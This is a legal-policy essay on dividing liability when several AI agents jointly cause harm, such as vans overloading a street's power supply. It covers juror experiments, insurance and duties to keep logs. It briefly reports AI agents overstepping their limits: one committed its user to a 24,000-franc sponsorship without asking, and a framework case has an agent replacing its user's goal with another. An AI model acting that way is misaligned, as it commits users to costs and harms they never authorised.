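These shifts can cost a victim a lot of money. If the loss is $100,000 and the user has no money, the last row's percentages would give the victim $30,000 under several liability and $75,000 under joint and several liability. The first row's percentages, which assign the system's blame to the deployer, would give the victim $55,000 and $90,000 respectively. Joint and several liability therefore protects the victim when blame shifts to a user who can't pay, but not when it shifts to the victim.

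Learning about joint and several liability barely affected the jurors' findings. In the group that learned the rule, 58 of 68 judgments had initially assigned the deployer no fault, and only two of these changed to assign it some. The estimated effect was 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.4 to 7.5, so a modest effect is still possible. Across the four rules with a threshold, findings became 3.9 percentage points more likely to fall on the victim's side of the threshold. One juror cut the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to restore the right to damages, and gave the same reasons as before.

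Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for parties that carelessly deploy or use generative AI and together cause an indivisible harm. They note that Nevada and Oregon generally use several liability but make exceptions for some toxic spills. Colorado's 2026 law instead divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault in discrimination claims over certain automated decisions.

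The experiment offers some reassurance that jurors would not invent fault to help a victim. It is less relevant to the vans because each case involved only one AI system and one deployer. The participants also did not deliberate together or learn who could pay, and in England a judge would almost certainly decide the owner's claim.

### Who do people think caused the harm?

Percentages of fault depend partly on intuition, and several experiments have tested people's intuitions about AI. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), participants read about a user who told an AI system to make money and a system that did so by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the system's causal role at 80 and the user's at 42. A different group, told that the user had ordered the hacking, rated the system at 62 and the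 user at 82.

When the story included a developer that had skipped safety tests, people rated the user as less of a cause, but their ratings of the AI system hardly changed. In another version, a language model planned the hacking and a separate tool carried it out. People rated the user 25 in that version, compared with 51 when the story described a single system, even though the user had given the same instruction. They rated the model 69 and the tool 78, compared with 80 for the single system.

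This suggests that a longer chain of agents can make the human at its start look less responsible. But the comparison used groups recruited for different experiments. The ratings also did not have to add up to 100, so a court could not use them as shares of a loss.

People seem to judge differently when they do not know who made the mistake. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 participants. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a harmful error in handling loans, but were not told which member was at fault. They gave a human who worked with an AI system about 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, than a human who worked with another person, even when they imagined being that human. The researchers attribute this to participants seeing the AI system as less free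 to decide.

Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, seem to have found the opposite. In their study, 300 adults held a human reviewer less responsible for a legal decision when an AI system did more of the work, with the average rating falling from 5.6 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale. However, the stories in which the AI did more also gave the reviewer less authority and fewer chances to intervene, which would be good reasons to blame the reviewer less. The surviving records don't explain why the researchers excluded 18 potential participants.

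In *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025), people blamed whichever party had broken a norm, human or machine. Together, the experiments suggest that people blame an AI system when they know it did something wrong, and otherwise blame the nearest human.

The vans belong in the second category because every agent's output looked ordinary. A jury might therefore blame the engineer on night duty at Z. That could be unfair to him, but it could help the owner, because Z would have to pay for harm caused by an employee's carelessness even though it is not vicariously liable for its agent.

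### Care, partners and insurance

A firm will spend more on safety if an accident would cost it more. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an overload each year, and Z could prevent it with a power limiter that costs £2,000 a year. The limiter is worth buying because it prevents an average loss of £9,000 a year. But under several liability, Z expects to pay only £1,800 a year (1% of £180,000), so it saves money by leaving the limiter out. Under joint and several liability, with Y unable to pay, Z expects to pay about £2,570 a year, so it has a reason to buy the limiter.

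Z's incentive to buy the limiter is unreliable because it depends on Y's finances. If Y could pay its share, Z would bear £180,000 under both rules and would again have no financial reason to buy the limiter. Y has little reason to be careful under any of the rules, since an insolvent firm has almost nothing to lose.

Joint and several liability also gives firms a reason to choose their partners carefully. Y's insolvency costs X about £192,900 under that rule but nothing under several liability, so X might let its agent use only services that prove they are insured. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain that in the United States a firm can be liable for choosing an agent carelessly. They think a claim for careless supervision is more likely when the firm's AI agent then picks other agents. Such a claim against X would depend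 on what limits X had placed on its agent's choices.

Gabison and Xian also discuss the idea that liability should fall on whoever could have avoided the accident most cheaply. In the van example, that party is probably Z, which controlled the chargers, and almost certainly not the delivery business. They recommend that AI providers and users divide the risk by contract, but agents that meet on an open network may have no contract beyond the network's terms. A promise from Y to reimburse X would also be worthless once Y was insolvent.

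Insurance could matter more to the owner than the choice of rule. If Y had £300,000 of cover, the owner would recover his full £900,000 under all four rules. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), a report for the European Commission by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, says compulsory insurance becomes more suitable as harm becomes more frequent or severe and operators become less able to pay. Insurers could also reward good design. *Acting with AI* suggests lower premiums for agents with better safeguards and higher ones for agents that can act without constraint.

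*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares ordinary liability with immunity for firms that accept measures such as outside audits and public disclosure, and with a scheme that compensates victims regardless of fault. Immunity alone would leave the owner with nothing if three audited agents overloaded the street. A compensation scheme would pay him, but it would weaken the firms' incentive to take care unless riskier firms contributed more.

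Nguyen and colleagues accept that joint and several liability could burden small and medium-sized AI firms and slow innovation, but they expect the benefits to justify this. The burden would be uneven. A start-up with no assets could not pay under any rule, while a modest firm with insurance and 5% of the fault could owe £900,000 instead of £45,000 if its partners became insolvent. Large firms might also refuse to connect their agents to those of small developers, which would then lose business even if they had never caused an accident.

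A volunteer who publishes an open-source scheduling agent has no sales revenue to pay for insurance and may not know who uses it. The Expert Group would place strict liability for risky technology on its operator, meaning the person who controls the risk and benefits from the operation. The operator would normally be the firm that runs the volunteer's agent.

None of the four rules gives every firm a reason to keep good records. A log showing that Y ignored a warning would help the owner win, and without one the owner may be unable to prove his case. Firms have more reason to keep logs under alternative liability, because a log may clear the firm that kept it, but the owner can use that rule only after proving that all the firms were careless.

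### Looking for the step that went wrong

*Acting with AI* starts from the relationship between a person and an AI agent rather than from the group that caused the harm. The court examines the log to find where the agent departed from the task its user had authorised, then asks who should have prevented the departure.

The framework sorts interactions into three types. If a person controls an AI system step by step, it is a tool, and ordinary rules about defective products apply. If the person and the system plan together, liability depends on who planned what. An agent that chooses how to achieve a user's goal resembles an independent contractor, so the user is generally not liable for methods he neither controlled nor approved. A professional who follows an AI system's advice must check it, but the developer may be liable if the system's output hid how uncertain the advice was. If the agent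 replaces the user's goal with another, the developer is strictly liable for a defective design.

Two real cases illustrate the difference. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The sponsorship was a means to his goal, so the case belongs under joint planning. The developer or deployer may be liable for letting the agent make such a commitment without asking him. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. If the system had carried a warning to check its citations, the lawyers would bear most of the responsibility.

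To classify a harmful step, a court would ask four questions. The answers for the vans show how the method works:

| Question | The full-power setting |
|---|---|
| Did a person set an overall goal? | Yes, to charge forty vans cheaply by morning |
| Does a chain of smaller goals or actions connect that goal to the step? | Yes, through the timetable and the call to Z's agent |
| Did the step stay within the agent's permissions? | Probably |
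| Did the agent take a high-risk step without confirmation? | Yes, if the risk to the street made it high-risk |

The case is therefore one of joint planning, so the user is probably not liable, and a developer or deployer may be liable for not making its agent ask for confirmation. But the framework does not identify which one, because Y's agent could have asked before scheduling forty vans and Z's before setting the chargers to full power. *Acting with AI* acknowledges that logs will be more complicated when several agents delegate to one another, and that a finding of responsibility does not help a victim if the liable party cannot pay. A court that blamed both Y and Z would still need a rule for dividing the loss.

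Its comparison with employment law is also incomplete. When an employee abandons his work for his own purposes, which lawyers call a "frolic", his employer usually stops being liable for him. This supports releasing the user when an agent abandons the task, but it does not explain why the developer should then be strictly liable. That needs a separate argument based on product safety.

### A civil duty modelled on the brawl offence

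*Acting with AI* would let courts draw conclusions against a party that controlled the logging and kept poor records, or make that party disprove the claim. The German brawl offence, which requires no proof of who caused the death, suggests a stronger rule for groups. A firm that connected its agent to other firms' agents without keeping adequate records could be liable for the group's harm unless it proved that its agent played no part. This rule is inferred from the criminal offence and is not existing law. It would lead to damages instead of a conviction.

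The chance to escape liability by disproving causation comes from Japan's Article 207, because a German brawler is guilty even if he proves that he did not cause the death. The reason for the duty to keep records resembles Justice Rand's argument about the hunters in *Cook v. Lewis*, because a firm that keeps no records makes it harder for the victim to prove his case.

Suppose X and Y kept full logs and Z kept none. The owner would have to prove that the agents' combined actions overloaded the street. Z would then owe £900,000, because Y's log shows the call to Z's agent. X and Y would be liable only if they had been careless. Suppose a weather service's agent also kept no log. If Y's log shows that the forecast arrived after Y's agent had fixed the timetable, and that no agent used the forecast, the weather service could rely on that log to prove that its agent played no part.

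The Expert Group made a similar proposal. Producers would have to build logging into their technology where proportionate. If a log was missing, or the victim could not get reasonable access to it, the court would presume the fact the log should have helped to prove, unless the defendant disproved it. An operator that had to pay because of this presumption could recover the money from a producer that had left out the logging features.

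The other part makes several firms jointly and severally liable if they provide a "commercial and technological unit". The victim must show that at least one element of the unit caused the harm in a way that creates liability, but need not show which. Relevant factors are joint marketing, technical interdependence, and how specific or exclusive the combination is. X, Y and Z would probably qualify if they had sold a fleet-charging package together, but probably not if their agents met overnight on an open network. The duty modelled on the brawl would cover such unconnected firms too, but only those without adequate records.

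A unit would also affect contribution. Suppose Y and Z formed a unit that was 50% at fault, and X had paid the owner. The Expert Group would let X recover the unit's entire £450,000 from Z. If Y and Z were unconnected, Z would owe X only its own £180,000, and X would bear the remaining £720,000. The proposal therefore gives firms a strong reason to check the finances of partners they form a unit with.

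Beckers and Teubner (2023), in *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, prefer a fund for harm from interconnected algorithms. They argue that ordinary liability fails when each algorithm acts correctly but together they make things worse, as in the flash crash. The industry would pay into the fund, so the owner could receive compensation even if X, Y and Z had all been careful and kept perfect logs, whereas the brawl duty would not help him. But because the whole industry would share the cost, Z would have less reason to buy a limiter.

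Connecting AI agents is usually useful and lawful, unlike joining a brawl, so any version of the duty that treats the connection itself as the wrong fails. A delivery firm, for example, does nothing wrong by looking for cheap electricity.

The objection is weaker if the wrong is connecting agents without keeping adequate records. A firm can benefit from connecting agents and still keep a log, just as a driver can use the roads and still carry insurance. The law would have to define an adequate record, perhaps by requiring firms to log each handover, as Srinivasan proposes. It would also need to limit the group to agents that exchanged information or instructions about the task, since thousands of agents may use the same network.

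The size of the penalty is harder to defend. The brawl offence has a light maximum sentence, but the civil duty would make Z pay the full £900,000 for a missing log, even if Z had lost the log in a disk failure and had taken every reasonable precaution against an overload. The Expert Group's presumption is more proportionate because it counts the missing log against Z only on points that the log should have helped to prove. Z could still avoid liability in negligence by showing with other evidence that it took reasonable care.
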